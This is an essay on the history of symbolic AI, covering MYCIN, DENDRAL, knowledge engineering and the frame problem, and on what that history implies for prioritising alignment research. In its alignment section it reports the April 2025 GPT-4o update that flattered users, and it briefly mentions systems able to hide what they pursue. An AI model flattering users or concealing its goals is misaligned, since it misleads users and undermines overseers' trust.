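# What symbolic AI's knowledge-engineering era teaches about which alignment problems to work on first

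## Symbolic AI, alignment, and what it means to put a problem first

Symbolic AI builds programs out of explicit symbols and rules. People write the rules, and the program draws conclusions from them by search or logical inference. This was the leading approach to artificial intelligence for most of the second half of the twentieth century. The leaders of several of the period's largest projects argued that before machines could do much that was useful, somebody had to extract what experts know, describe change in logic, or write down common sense. Programs that learn from data later reached many of the same goals, mostly without anyone having solved those problems first.

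Researchers in AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend, now face similar decisions. They cannot work on everything at once, and they do not know how engineers will build the systems that matter most. Whether the history of symbolic AI can help them depends on what it means to put a problem first, and people have meant quite different things by that.

### Facts, rules and learned weights

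Suppose a program for planning dinners contains three lines:

- Fact: The soup contains flour.
- Fact: Ruth has coeliac disease.
- Rule: If a dish contains flour and a guest has coeliac disease, then the dish is unsafe for that guest.

The program derives from these three lines that the soup is unsafe for Ruth. It matches one half of the rule's condition to the soup and the other half to Ruth. Since both hold, it adds the conclusion to its facts, where another rule could use it. The three lines are the *knowledge base*. The code that does the matching is the *inference engine*, and it contains nothing about soup or illness. The same code could work on bacterial infections if it were given a different knowledge base.

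MYCIN, a program that a Stanford group built in the 1970s to advise physicians on antibiotics, had this design. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the opening chapter of its builders' 1984 account, describes a store of if-then rules kept apart from the mechanism that applies them. MYCIN mostly ran its rules backward. In the dinner example, that would mean starting with the question of whether the soup is safe for Ruth, looking for a rule whose conclusion bears on it, and asking the user for the facts that the rule needs. The rules stay the same whichever way the engine runs them. The builders called the work of getting an expert's knowledge into the knowledge base *knowledge engineering*, a term they credit to their colleague Edward Feigenbaum.

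The dinner program also goes wrong easily. It would reject rice flour, which is harmless to Ruth, and allow barley, which isn't flour but would make her ill. The program can't detect either mistake, so somebody has to think of each case and write another line.

A neural network would contain none of these lines. Its designers would collect many thousands of records, each pairing a dish and a guest with what happened after the meal, and train the network on them. The network consists of layers of simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical strength called a weight. Whenever the network's output is wrong, a training algorithm adjusts the weights a little to make the error smaller. Such models learn their tasks from data "instead of relying on hand-written instructions", in the words of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent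 experts. With enough records, the network may well handle rice flour and barley correctly, even though it contains no rule about flour.

*Deep Learning for AI* (Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, 2021) traces the difference to two views of intelligence. The view inspired by logic holds that intelligence is essentially step-by-step reasoning with symbols, which have no inner structure and get their meaning from their relations to other symbols. In the view inspired by the brain, the essence of intelligence is learning representations from data. In the paper's example of the benefit of learning, a network represents Tuesday and Thursday by similar lists of numbers, so much of what it has learned about one carries over to the other without a rule to that effect.

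The balance between the two approaches took a long time to change. Avigad (2025), in *Is Mathematics Obsolete?*, places the decisive shift in a series of public successes: IBM's Watson winning the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, the Go program AlphaGo beating Lee Sedol in 2016, and the language model GPT-3 in 2020. Avigad, a logician who watched this from the symbolic side, also points out that symbolic methods are still in use. Lean, a system for writing and checking mathematical proofs, is entirely symbolic, and DeepMind's AlphaProof ran a learning algorithm on top of it to solve three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

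### Alignment

*From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) defines an AI system as aligned if it behaves according to the values of some particular entity, which may be a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. Alignment is therefore the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and more broadly what is good for people. OpenAI's post *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, from April 2025, describes a small alignment failure. The company had updated the model behind ChatGPT, partly by training it on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give to answers, and the new version flattered users. OpenAI blamed too much weight on short-term feedback, described the answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous", and withdrew the update about a week after releasing it. The ratings were a proxy for what the company wanted, but they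 did not fully match it. Burden et al. had written two years earlier that developers know how to train a system towards a proxy for what people want, but do not yet know how to train it directly towards what people want.

That failure was easy to see and reverse. Much alignment research concerns failures that might be neither, which is the main reason arguments about what to do first are urgent.

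### Three ways to depend on a problem

An *ordering claim* is the claim that people must solve problem A before they can make useful progress on problem B. This is much stronger than saying that A is important or that solving it would help. Useful progress on B while A remains unsolved would usually refute an ordering claim, but not the weaker claim that A is a sensible place to start. The meaning of an ordering claim depends on the word "must", which can express at least three different relations.

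*Logical dependence* means that B cannot be stated without A. A couple cannot ask whether they have gone over budget until they have a budget. With *practical dependence*, B makes sense on its own but takes too much work to pursue without A. A reader in a large library with no catalogue could in principle find a book by walking along every shelf. With *strategic dependence*, B will go badly unless A is ready by a certain time. Some travel vaccines take weeks to work, so a traveller needs them well before departure, even though they could still make the trip unvaccinated.

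Symbolic AI relied heavily on logical arguments about what had to come first. If thinking consists of operations on symbolic statements, a machine needs those statements before it can think, so writing them has to come first. The same reasoning governed early work on language. *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* (Dhar, 2023) recounts that researchers expected a machine to understand and produce language by following its rules, once they had fully specified them. The inference is valid, but its premise described one way of building such a machine, and researchers treated it as a description of the task. A dependence that looks logical may therefore hold only within a particular method, and people who work within that method are badly placed to notice.

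Practical dependence more clearly varies with the method, because the effort required can change. Once someone has scanned the library's books and made every word searchable, the reader can manage without the catalogue.

Strategic claims need different evidence. A traveller who boards without a vaccination hasn't shown whether it was necessary. Similarly, rapid progress in building capable AI is no argument against having to solve alignment by a deadline, and if anything it brings the deadline closer. Burden et al. make a strategic claim when they write that humanity is probably still "racing to meet a deadline", because alignment research is proving harder than advancing AI capabilities and sufficiently powerful systems would be fatal even if only slightly misaligned. An opponent has to dispute one of those reasons or argue that alignment will more or less take care of itself. Burden et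 al. report an argument of the latter kind from the researcher Ben Garfinkel, who notes that understanding what an operator intends is part of what people ordinarily call intelligence. Developers may therefore find it hard to build a highly capable system that is very bad at understanding intentions. But a system can understand an intention without acting on it, and the argument is weaker for systems that can hide what they are pursuing.

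Researchers can also accept the deadline and still put some problems off. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) does this for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that matches highly skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The plan is to work now on risks that foreseeable capabilities could bring and to defer others, including the novel risks of superintelligence, because safeguards are much easier to design when people know how the dangerous capability arises. This requires the further assumption that capabilities will not leap ahead without a matching leap in computing power and research effort. If they did, a deferred problem could arrive before anybody had started on it.

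This limits what the history can settle. A symbolic project that lost out to machine learning is fairly direct evidence against logical and practical ordering claims of the same kind, but much weaker evidence against strategic ones.

### Paradigms and overtaken problems

A *paradigm* here means the set of tools and procedures people use to build AI systems at a given time. Economists of technology use the word similarly. *Technological paradigms, patterns of learning and development* (Cimoli and Dosi, 1995) describes a technological paradigm as including a community's shared ideas of "how to do things" and how to improve them, together with a basic model of the product that engineers keep refining. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* likewise treats the current AI paradigm as a suite of technical approaches. These approaches rely on more computation and data, on learning and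 search to exploit them, and on algorithms that do so more efficiently. The Google DeepMind plan assumes that this paradigm will continue for the foreseeable future, partly because the company thinks this is most likely and partly because nobody can plan safeguards without some picture of how AI will develop. If the picture is wrong, the safety research may not apply to the systems that need it, which is the worry behind the phrase "paradigmatic gap".

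Thomas Kuhn, the philosopher and historian of science who made the word "paradigm" famous, meant more by it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, he used it for the theories, values, instruments and even metaphysics that a scientific community shares, and more narrowly for the exemplary pieces of research that the community imitates. He also held that theories from different paradigms have no common measure, whereas anyone can run a rule-based program and a neural network on the same test and compare the scores.

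A new method *overtakes* a problem when it reaches the goal without first solving that problem. Whether the earlier work on the problem was a mistake depends partly on what happens to the problem afterwards.

Sometimes a problem stops mattering without being solved. People who travelled in the 1980s had to make sure they had the right coins for a telephone box, until mobile phones made the coins unnecessary.

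In other cases the new method solves the problem as a by-product. A new courier who plans to memorise the street map before taking any jobs could instead start delivering, and would know the streets after a couple of months. Language models have acquired a good deal of everyday knowledge in roughly this way. Their basic training task is to predict the next piece of a text, and doing that well takes a great many facts about the world. Nobody entered these facts by hand, which is how the builders of Cyc set out to write common sense into a knowledge base. The courier, however, may be unable to draw the map. Dhar makes a similar complaint about neural networks, that what they have learned is spread across their weights, where people find it very hard to read.

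How much that loss matters depends on what the goal was. MYCIN's builders wanted an expert system to give expert-level solutions, to be understandable, and to take in new knowledge easily. Learned systems have overtaken knowledge engineering in the quality of their solutions, but they are less understandable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still lists poor understanding of models' inner workings among the difficulties of managing AI risk. A claim that some problem "did not need solving" can therefore be judged only against a clearly described goal.

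The remaining possibility is that the problem returns in another form. Phone cameras freed people from deciding which pictures were worth taking, but left them with thousands to sort through. Engineers see the same pattern; in an example from Cimoli and Dosi, a faster machine tool needs new cutting materials, which then force changes in other parts of the machine. When AI researchers grew tired of extracting rules from experts, they turned to algorithms that find rules in data. But to predict pneumonia from old hospital records, in an example from Dhar, somebody still had to turn each scan into terms such as "inflammation", condense the physician's notes into features that the algorithm could process, and label the cases. Putting human knowledge into machine-readable terms was now a smaller and different job, but still a bottleneck. Deep learning, which takes in raw images and text, later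 removed much of that work.

### Four questions

We can compare cases as different as a medical program and a mathematical theory of agents by asking, for each, what people put first, what argument they gave for doing so, what overtook it, and what remained useful.

In the 2000s, for example, neural-network researchers commonly believed that networks with many layers were too hard to train directly. They therefore worked first on a preparatory step, training one layer at a time on unlabelled data to reconstruct its own input, before training the whole network on the actual task. This preparation gave the weights a starting point from which ordinary training worked. Later, deep networks made of rectified linear units, which output zero when their total input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged, proved easy to train without layer-by-layer preparation. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton call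 this "an unexpected and pleasant surprise".

The preparatory step lost most of its importance as a way of getting training started. But pre-training a network on unlabelled data before tuning it for a task also turned out to help it perform better on examples it had not seen. Unlabelled text is also available in enormous quantities, and pre-training on it became the standard first stage in building large language models, years after the difficulty that had motivated the technique had largely gone.

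## Expert systems and the problem of getting knowledge out of experts

The case for knowledge engineering grew out of DENDRAL, a program that helped chemists work out how the atoms in an organic molecule are joined. A Stanford group began work on it in 1965. DENDRAL mainly used data from a mass spectrometer, which breaks molecules apart and records the masses of the fragments as a spectrum. The program first used rules about fragmentation to guess which groups of atoms the molecule contained. A search algorithm then listed the complete structures that fitted those guesses. Finally, the program predicted a spectrum for each structure and ranked the structures by how closely the prediction matched the measured one.

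*The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (Feigenbaum, 1977) describes a molecule for which the mass spectrometry rules alone would have left more than 1.25 million candidates. When Feigenbaum's group also gave the program nuclear magnetic resonance data and some simple rules for interpreting them, only the correct candidate remained. The extra data explain some of the improvement, but the program could not have used them without the rules.

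Feigenbaum concluded from cases like this that a program's problem-solving power comes mainly from specialist knowledge and only secondarily from its method of inference. His slogan was "in the knowledge is the power". He offered this as a hypothesis drawn from experience, and pointed out that people are much the same, since a chess master is unlikely to be an expert algebraist as well. Richard Sutton later argued roughly the reverse in what he called the "bitter lesson", that general methods with more computing power end up beating built-in human knowledge.

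DENDRAL's own record only partly supports the slogan. The program rivalled expert chemists at interpreting instrument data only for the few families of molecules on which it had specialist knowledge. But its search method mattered a good deal when chemists supplied the constraints themselves, because no human could match the algorithm, which provably listed every legal structure exactly once.

### Why acquisition came first

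If a program's power comes from knowledge, somebody has to supply that knowledge, and Feigenbaum thought experts could not simply write it down. Much of what they know consists of good guesses and good practice, and an expert "knows more than he is aware of knowing". A knowledge engineer therefore had to draw it out by working through many particular problems with the expert. Feigenbaum's group came to see this as "the bottleneck problem" in building useful programs. This was a claim of practical dependence, in the terms used earlier, because the group thought that building many expert systems would take too much work without a better way of acquiring knowledge, not that building one was inconceivable.

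PUFF, a program for diagnosing lung disease, took less than 50 hours of a specialist's time, partly because the engineers reused MYCIN's inference engine without its rules about infections. They went through 100 cases with the specialist and wrote 55 rules, none of which appeared in a medical textbook. He was sometimes surprised by wrong diagnoses that followed logically from rules he had already given the engineers. On 150 new cases, the program agreed with him roughly 90 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the disease and how strictly the group defined agreement.

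Fifty hours was a minor bottleneck, but PUFF had a small task with standard measurements. Dhar writes that collaborations between experts and knowledge engineers could take years or even decades.

### How MYCIN reached a conclusion

MYCIN had a harder task because its rules were rarely certain. Suppose it is trying to identify a bacterium's family. Two of its actual rules, 37 and 27, work together as follows.

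1. The inference engine looks for rules whose conclusions concern the bacterium's family, and finds Rule 37. This rule has four conditions. The bacterium must be gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test), rod-shaped, and able to grow with or without oxygen, and the patient must have caught the infection outside hospital.
2. The laboratory has already reported the stain and the shape. The engine does not know about oxygen, so it makes that its new goal and finds Rule 27, which supplies evidence of strength 0.8 that the bacterium can grow either way.
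3. The engine returns to Rule 37 and asks the physician where the patient caught the infection. A physician who types "why" at this point sees the rule that prompted the question.
4. If the answer is "outside hospital", all four conditions hold. Rule 37 has a strength of 0.8, which the engine multiplies by the certainty of the weakest condition, also 0.8. The result is evidence of strength 0.64 that the bacterium belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*.

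These strengths are *certainty factors*, numbers between −1 and 1 that represent how much a piece of evidence should raise or lower belief in a hypothesis. They differ from probabilities, which represent how strongly someone should believe a hypothesis given everything they know.

Several rules often support the same hypothesis. MYCIN's Rule 85 assigns a factor of 0.6 to the hypothesis that an organism is *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* when a patient with weakened defences has a gram-negative rod in the blood. Suppose a second rule assigns the same hypothesis 0.4. For two positive factors X and Y, the combined factor is X + Y × (1 − X), so the result is 0.6 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.76. The second rule closes 40 percent of the gap between 0.6 and certainty, and the order in which the rules fire doesn't change the result.

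Negative evidence caused more trouble. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter of the builders' 1984 account, describes eight or nine rules that together push a hypothesis to 0.999. In the original scheme, one contrary rule with a strength of 0.8 reduced that to 0.199, just below MYCIN's 0.2 cutoff for considering a hypothesis. Bill van Melle, a member of the group, changed the formula so that the same evidence gave about 0.99.

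Heckerman's *The Certainty-Factor Model* raises a more basic objection, that the formula for combining certainty factors works properly only when the pieces of evidence are independent once the truth or falsity of the hypothesis is known. Suppose radio, television and a newspaper all report thousands of deaths after the Chernobyl disaster, and each report has a certainty factor of 0.6. The formula combines them to about 0.94, even if all three came from the same source and the second and third should add very little.

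MYCIN's builders wanted rules that people could write, understand and change one at a time. Heckerman argues that uncertain knowledge cannot be split up this way. A ringing burglar alarm is evidence of a burglary, but much weaker evidence if the radio has just reported an earthquake that could have set it off, so whoever writes the burglary rule has to consider earthquakes too. MYCIN's rules also usually required physicians to judge how strongly a symptom points to a disease, though they find it easier to judge how often the disease produces the symptom.

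Part of the acquisition problem came from the format engineers used to record knowledge. Heckerman recommends belief networks, which are diagrams showing which things depend directly on which, with probabilities attached. They let experts state their knowledge in whichever direction suits them, which made acquisition easier without any learning from data.

The flaws in the arithmetic did little harm to MYCIN itself. Its builders found that its decisions did not depend on precise certainty factors, and that experts needed only four or five levels of strength. The task also helped, because MYCIN had to recommend drugs that would cover the likely and dangerous organisms, and did not have to identify a single one as the cause.

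### The 1979 evaluation

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) tested whether those recommendations were good. An earlier evaluation had been hard to interpret because the judges knew which advice came from the program. For the new one, a physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods selected ten past meningitis cases for their variety and difficulty. MYCIN, five Stanford faculty specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received, making ten prescriptions per case.

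Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all the prescriptions, without knowing who had written them or that one of the prescribers was a computer. A prescription counts as acceptable in the table if the specialist considered it equivalent to their own or a reasonable alternative.

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (of 80) | Cases acceptable to a majority (of 10) | Cases that left a treatable infection uncovered |
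|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MYCIN | 52 | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 1 | 50 | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 2 | 48 | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 3 | 46 | 4 | 0 |
| Actual treatment | 46 | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 4 | 44 | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty 5 | 34 | 3 | 0 |
| Student | 24 | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN ranked first, but its lead of two ratings over the best faculty member is too small to show that it was better. Even with only ten cases, it is much safer to conclude that it was about as good. MYCIN also prescribed more selectively than the doctors who had treated the patients. Neither left a treatable infection uncovered, but the doctors often achieved this by giving several broad-spectrum drugs where one or none would have been enough.

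Even the best-rated faculty member wrote prescriptions that the outside specialists rejected more than a third of the time. Experts in this field disagreed about a good deal, so there was no single body of knowledge to get out of them. MYCIN's builders never found a tool for reconciling experts who thought in different concepts. Their best solution was to appoint a "czar" to keep the knowledge base consistent.

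### Why doctors never used it

Physicians never used MYCIN routinely, and the builders stopped developing it in 1978. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, another chapter of the 1984 account, gives their reasons, which have little to do with the quality of MYCIN's advice. Most physicians were satisfied with how they already chose antibiotics. To consult MYCIN, they would have had to find a free terminal, log on and type answers to a long series of questions, many about laboratory results already stored on other Stanford computers. When the machine was busy, a consultation could take half an hour or more.

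Other obstacles included money and the departure of two medical experts from Stanford. But the builders thought they could have tested the program on hospital wards with fairly little extra effort. They decided against it because they expected doctors to reject the program. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter, says they were "naive" to have believed that a proven need and a high-performing program would be enough.

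MYCIN's knowledge base also went out of date. Within five years, a new generation of cephalosporins, a class of antibiotics, had changed the treatment of several common infections, and MYCIN's rules did not cover the new drugs. Even with a perfect method of acquiring knowledge in 1978, developers would have had to keep using it to update the rules.

The group's next program, ONCOCIN, helped doctors give chemotherapy to patients in experimental treatment plans. The builders chose this task largely because it avoided MYCIN's difficulties. Much of the knowledge already existed in written protocols, so they had less to extract. Doctors already filled in a form at each visit, and ONCOCIN replaced it with five to seven minutes at a terminal. The program was in limited use at Stanford's cancer clinic from May 1981. One clinic is a small sample, but the same group got a program into use with much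 the same technology by choosing a different task and fitting the program into the working day.

### Boom, bust and absorption

By then companies had started building expert systems. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, puts investment at around $1 billion in 1985 alone. An often-cited success was R1, also known as XCON, which worked out how to configure the minicomputers that Digital Equipment Corporation sold. Unlike MYCIN, it ran its rules forward. Knowledge of a company's own products was perhaps less private than a physician's judgement, but a configuration program needs new rules whenever the products change.

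Some of the best evidence that acquiring knowledge was expensive came from the market. Several firms sold "shells", which were inference engines with empty knowledge bases, much like the one PUFF's engineers had borrowed from MYCIN. According to Senator, shells were not a viable business, because most of the cost lay in acquiring and representing the knowledge, and customers wanted systems that already contained it.

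The boom ended in the late 1980s. Expert systems were expensive to maintain, could not learn, and gave unreliable answers near the limits of their knowledge bases. This brittleness led the builders of Cyc to try to write down common sense. Senator also gives reasons for the decline that better knowledge acquisition would not have addressed. Diagnosis is a small part of a doctor's job, so automating it saves little time. An airline reservation may pass through several people's hands over several days, so a program that helps with one has to work closely with the database that everyone shares. Senator wants the field to learn from the episode, and his short retrospective does not measure how many projects failed for each reason, but it agrees with what MYCIN's builders wrote about their own program four decades earlier.

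Expectations were also a factor. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik's *Expert Systems* (1986) already contrasted the excitement with the results of actual projects and proposed guidelines for choosing suitable applications.

Rules survived afterwards as one component among many in ordinary business software. Rule processing became a feature of Oracle and other database systems, and R1's programming language had descendants, including a tool that influenced CLIPS, NASA's system for writing rule-based programs. Senator sees the emphasis on stand-alone AI systems as the dead end.

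### Was acquisition the bottleneck?

Knowledge acquisition probably was the main obstacle to building a program that gives expert advice. MYCIN's builders, like Feigenbaum, ended up calling it the critical bottleneck, and the fate of the shells supports them. But PUFF and MYCIN both reached roughly expert performance on narrow tasks while the general problem remained unsolved, because people put in the hours. The claim that acquisition had to be solved before *any* useful expert system could exist was therefore wrong. It is more plausible as a claim about building many such systems with little labor.

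Acquiring knowledge was only one of several difficulties in getting a program into use, and in MYCIN's case it was not the decisive one. Even if MYCIN's medical knowledge had been doubled, doctors would still have had to retype laboratory results, and they might well have had to answer more questions, since the number of questions grew with the knowledge base.

Maintenance is harder to classify. It could count as part of the same bottleneck, since updating a rule means acquiring knowledge again, but it also depends on how much of the original reasoning the engineers kept. A MYCIN rule might link a finding directly to a conclusion and omit the two or three steps of medical reasoning in between. The program performed well without those steps, but a newcomer could not easily see why the rule was there. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* argues that making the missing knowledge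 explicit would make such a system easier to understand and modify. That requires extracting more knowledge at the start, so a team in a hurry to fill its knowledge base has a reason to leave the intermediate reasoning out.

### What learning removed and what it left

In the paper that named the bottleneck, Feigenbaum also describes the first way around it, a program called Meta-DENDRAL that inferred fragmentation rules from the measured spectra of known molecules. It started with the most general rule possible, made it more specific step by step as long as the evidence supported doing so, and then refined or discarded rules that failed on other examples. It rediscovered rules that Feigenbaum's group had already obtained from experts. It also found good new rules for several related families of molecules whose fragmentation chemists had not fully worked out, and a chemistry journal published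 the results. People still had to supply the form of the rules and the way of describing molecules.

MYCIN's builders lacked the resources to try this. They also saw an obstacle in the *credit assignment problem*, which is working out which rule was at fault when a chain of several rules leads to a wrong answer. They left this task largely to the human expert. The standard method of training neural networks handles it automatically by calculating how much each weight contributed to the error. Engineers now need records of what experts did, or of what happened to the patients, rather than an expert who can put private knowledge into words.

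Large language models pick up extensive knowledge from text, but Senator points out that nobody has curated it and that some of it may be wrong.

Some of the old difficulties came back. Dhar notes that a model trained to predict pneumonia from one hospital's cases would not necessarily work at a hospital nearby. Pre-trained models are meant to reduce this kind of brittleness. Explanation became harder, because a network has no rule to display when someone types "why". Physicians surveyed by MYCIN's builders in the early 1980s had rated a program's ability to explain its reasoning as the most important requirement for accepting its advice.

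Learning also does not by itself connect a program to the laboratory's computers, or give doctors who are content with their own prescriptions a reason to consult it. It does not settle what counts as a good prescription either. If engineers had trained a network on the judgements of the eight specialists in the 1979 evaluation, they would have had to decide how to handle cases where the specialists disagreed.

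## The frame problem and the plan to describe the world in logic

MYCIN's builders wrote rules for one task and kept those that made the program give good advice. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes wanted AI research to start with how to describe the world. Their 1969 paper, *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, divides intelligence into an epistemological part, which is a description of the world from which the answers to problems follow, and a heuristic part, which is the mechanism that finds those answers and decides what to do. McCarthy and Hayes thought that most AI research had gone into the heuristic part, so they devoted their paper to the epistemological part.

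Hayes turned this into a programme of work in his "Naive Physics Manifesto" of 1978. He wanted researchers to write down in logic most of what ordinary people know about the everyday physical world, including objects, liquids and movement, and to put off writing programs that would use it. The resulting theory could include things that physicists reject, such as a "force" of sucking, as long as people reason with them. It had to be big, because everyday concepts depend on one another and a theory that covered only a few would probably get them wrong.

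People who worked in this order became known as logicists. Birnbaum (1991) criticises them at length in *Rigor mortis* but finds one of their arguments, which goes back to McCarthy, particularly compelling. The argument is that a machine can use an explicitly stated fact for purposes its designer never foresaw. The fact that water runs downhill, for example, can help a machine predict a flood, plan a drain or explain a damp cellar, whereas a MYCIN rule about bacteria helps with diagnosis and little else.

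### Why painting a block must not move it

McCarthy and Hayes described change with the *situation calculus*. A situation is the state of the world at some moment, and do(a, s) is the situation that results from performing action a in situation s.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives an example with two rules: painting an object a certain colour makes it that colour, and moving an object to a certain place puts it there. Suppose a red block is in the house, and someone paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. Anyone would expect a blue block in the garden, but the rules prove only that the block is in the garden. They leave open the possibility that moving it changed its colour.

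The obvious remedy is to add that moving an object leaves its colour alone and that painting it leaves its position alone. Logicists call such statements *frame axioms*, and the *frame problem* is how to avoid writing so many of them. With 100 actions and 1,000 changeable facts, there are 100,000 action-fact pairs. If each action changes five facts, the other 99,500 pairs each need a frame axiom.

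Most symbolic programs got around this with what Drew McDermott, a Yale researcher, called the "sleeping dog" strategy. The program keeps a list of what is currently true, changes the entries that an action affects, and leaves the others alone. This let engineers build planning programs without solving the frame problem. But the strategy is part of how a program runs, and the logicists wanted a correct description of the world before anyone wrote the program.

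### A gun that unloads itself

The logicists needed a general rule that facts stay the same unless there is reason to think otherwise. Classical logic cannot express this rule, because adding a statement to a classical theory never removes a conclusion. If someone has proved that a block stays blue when it is moved, they cannot withdraw that conclusion on learning that the block landed in a pot of red paint. In the late 1970s, researchers began to develop *nonmonotonic* logics, in which new information can cancel old conclusions.

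McCarthy's version, *circumscription*, minimizes exceptions. Under a single axiom, a fact remains true after an action unless that combination of fact and action is "abnormal". A conclusion then follows if it is true in every way the world could be in which the set of abnormalities cannot be made any smaller.

Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, tested this on a short story known as the Yale shooting problem. A man is alive. Someone loads a gun, waits, and shoots him. Under the axioms, loading makes the gun loaded, and shooting someone with a loaded gun kills him, which counts as an abnormality because he stops being alive. The axioms include nothing unusual about waiting. Two versions of the story satisfy these axioms with a minimal set of abnormalities.

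| Version | After loading | After waiting | After shooting | The one abnormality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | Alive, gun loaded | Alive, gun loaded | Dead | The shot ends his life |
| Unintended | Alive, gun loaded | Alive, gun not loaded | Alive | The gun becomes unloaded during the wait |

Since each version has one abnormality and neither set contains the other, circumscription gives no reason to prefer the first. The only conclusion about the man is that he ends up alive or dead. Hanks and McDermott got the same result in two other nonmonotonic logics, including one that McDermott had helped invent.

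People prefer the intended version because they follow the story forward in time and assume that things stay normal for as long as possible. Several researchers soon built this preference into a logic. Kautz's *The Logic of Persistence* used a generalised form of circumscription, and Yoav Shoham and Vladimir Lifschitz had their own versions. Hanks and McDermott objected that the new preference isn't a general law either, because if years pass between the waiting and the shot, it becomes reasonable to think that the gun is no longer loaded. They also objected that researchers were now working out the right answer by other means and then looking for an axiom that would produce it, so the axioms usually ended up as "hopefully harmless decorations to the actual theory".

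This was a serious objection because the frame problem was supposed to be the showcase for these logics. The objection didn't show that logic could not describe change.

### One axiom per fact

Reiter (1991), in *The frame problem in the situation calculus*, found a solution that needs no defaults at all. His *successor-state axioms* are organised by fact instead of by action. For each kind of fact, one axiom gives every way in which it can become true or stop being true. For colour, it could read:

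Colour(x, c, do(a, s)) ⟺ a = Paint(x, c), or [Colour(x, c, s) and a ≠ Paint(x, c′) for every other colour c′]

In words, an object has a colour after an action if and only if the action painted it that colour, or it already had that colour and the action did not paint it a different one. Moving the block does not paint it, so the block stays blue. It also stays blue when someone opens a window or does anything else unrelated to paint. In the earlier example, about 1,000 of these axioms replace 99,500 frame axioms. They also need some bookkeeping, such as a statement that actions with different names are different actions.

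The shooting story also comes out right. The gun is loaded after an action if and only if the action was to load it or it was loaded already. The man is alive after an action if and only if he was alive before and the action was not a shot from a loaded gun. So loading makes the gun loaded, waiting leaves it loaded, and the shot kills him.

This approach requires the writer to know every way a fact can change. Under the axiom just given, nothing ever unloads the gun. If unloading is possible, someone has to think of it and add it. Reiter's subtitle calls the approach "a simple solution (sometimes)", and the simple form has trouble with indirect effects, such as a spoon that changes place because someone moved the cup it was in. Brachman and Levesque (2005) note in their lecture slides that the basic situation calculus also cannot express how long an action takes, two actions at once, or a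 continuous push.

Thielscher (1999) points out in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus* that Reiter solved only the representational part of the frame problem, which is how to write the facts down. A program may still have to do a lot of computation to establish that they are unchanged. To find out whether the block is blue after fifty actions, it may have to apply the colour axiom fifty times, and do the same for every other fact it needs.

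Still, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the technical problem as "more-or-less solved". The solution mattered mainly to people already committed to logic, since researchers who build robots without sentence-like descriptions of the world do not run into the logical frame problem in their daily work. In the terms used earlier, other methods overtook the problem, although logicists also solved it.

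Philosophers had meanwhile used the same name for the harder question of how a robot decides which of its beliefs to reconsider when it acts. Suppose a robot takes a teacup out of a cupboard. If it is making tea, it matters that the cup can now be filled. If it is cleaning the cupboard, it matters more that part of the shelf is now bare. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a longtime critic of AI, argued that rules for deciding what is relevant would need further rules for recognising the context, and so on without end. A robot can use successor-state axioms to work out how an action affects any fact it checks, but it still needs some other way to choose which facts to check.

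### McDermott changes his mind

McDermott attacked the logicist order of work, which he had supported, before Reiter's solution appeared. His "A Critique of Pure Reason" was published in 1987 with a set of replies. McCarthy (1986), in *Logic in AI*, called the critique a "recantation" by a prominent advocate of logic and told other users of logic to pay careful attention.

McDermott reconstructs the case for logicism. Programs need a lot of knowledge, which must be represented in them somehow, so it seems sensible to write the knowledge down first, in a notation with a precise meaning, and write the program later. But axioms without a program can be checked only by looking at what follows from them. That is a good test only if much of human thinking is deduction, or close to it, and McDermott had concluded that it isn't. For example, someone who sees an empty soda cup and works out how it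 got there is inferring a likely cause, which doesn't follow deductively from the cup being there. McDermott considers six defences of the logicist programme, including an appeal to nonmonotonic logic, and rejects them all.

If he was right, researchers cannot finish the description before starting on the reasoning, because they need the reasoning to find out whether the description is any good. Hayes's programme relied on being able to do the description first.

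The replies disagreed about how much of the programme to give up. In *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, Doyle (1987), who had developed a nonmonotonic logic with McDermott, was ready to drop deduction. But he thought researchers should still specify what an agent knows before programming it, and should include its preferences and plans as well as its beliefs. In *Searching Beyond Reason*, Bobrow and Stefik (1987) thought McDermott had not gone far enough, and compared him to a child who has worked out that there is no Santa Claus but doesn't want to believe it.

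*Metacritique of Mcdermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (Hewitt, 1986) raised a different problem, that real knowledge is inconsistent. One model of a nuclear plant may imply that the plant is safe on a given day while another implies that it is not, and deduction offers no way to choose between them. Hewitt proposed using many small theories, each consistent in itself, and settling conflicts between them by debate and negotiation. Cyc's builders also came to divide its knowledge into "microtheories".

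In *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986), McCarthy conceded that nobody had yet written down what people know separately from how they use it, and that serious problems remained even in toy worlds. He also thought Hayes's version of naive physics was on the wrong track. But his group had produced two new solutions to the shooting problem within months, and he considered logic "the only game in town". He thought critics could beat the logicists only by finding another approach that was "a lot better and isn't just logic in disguise".

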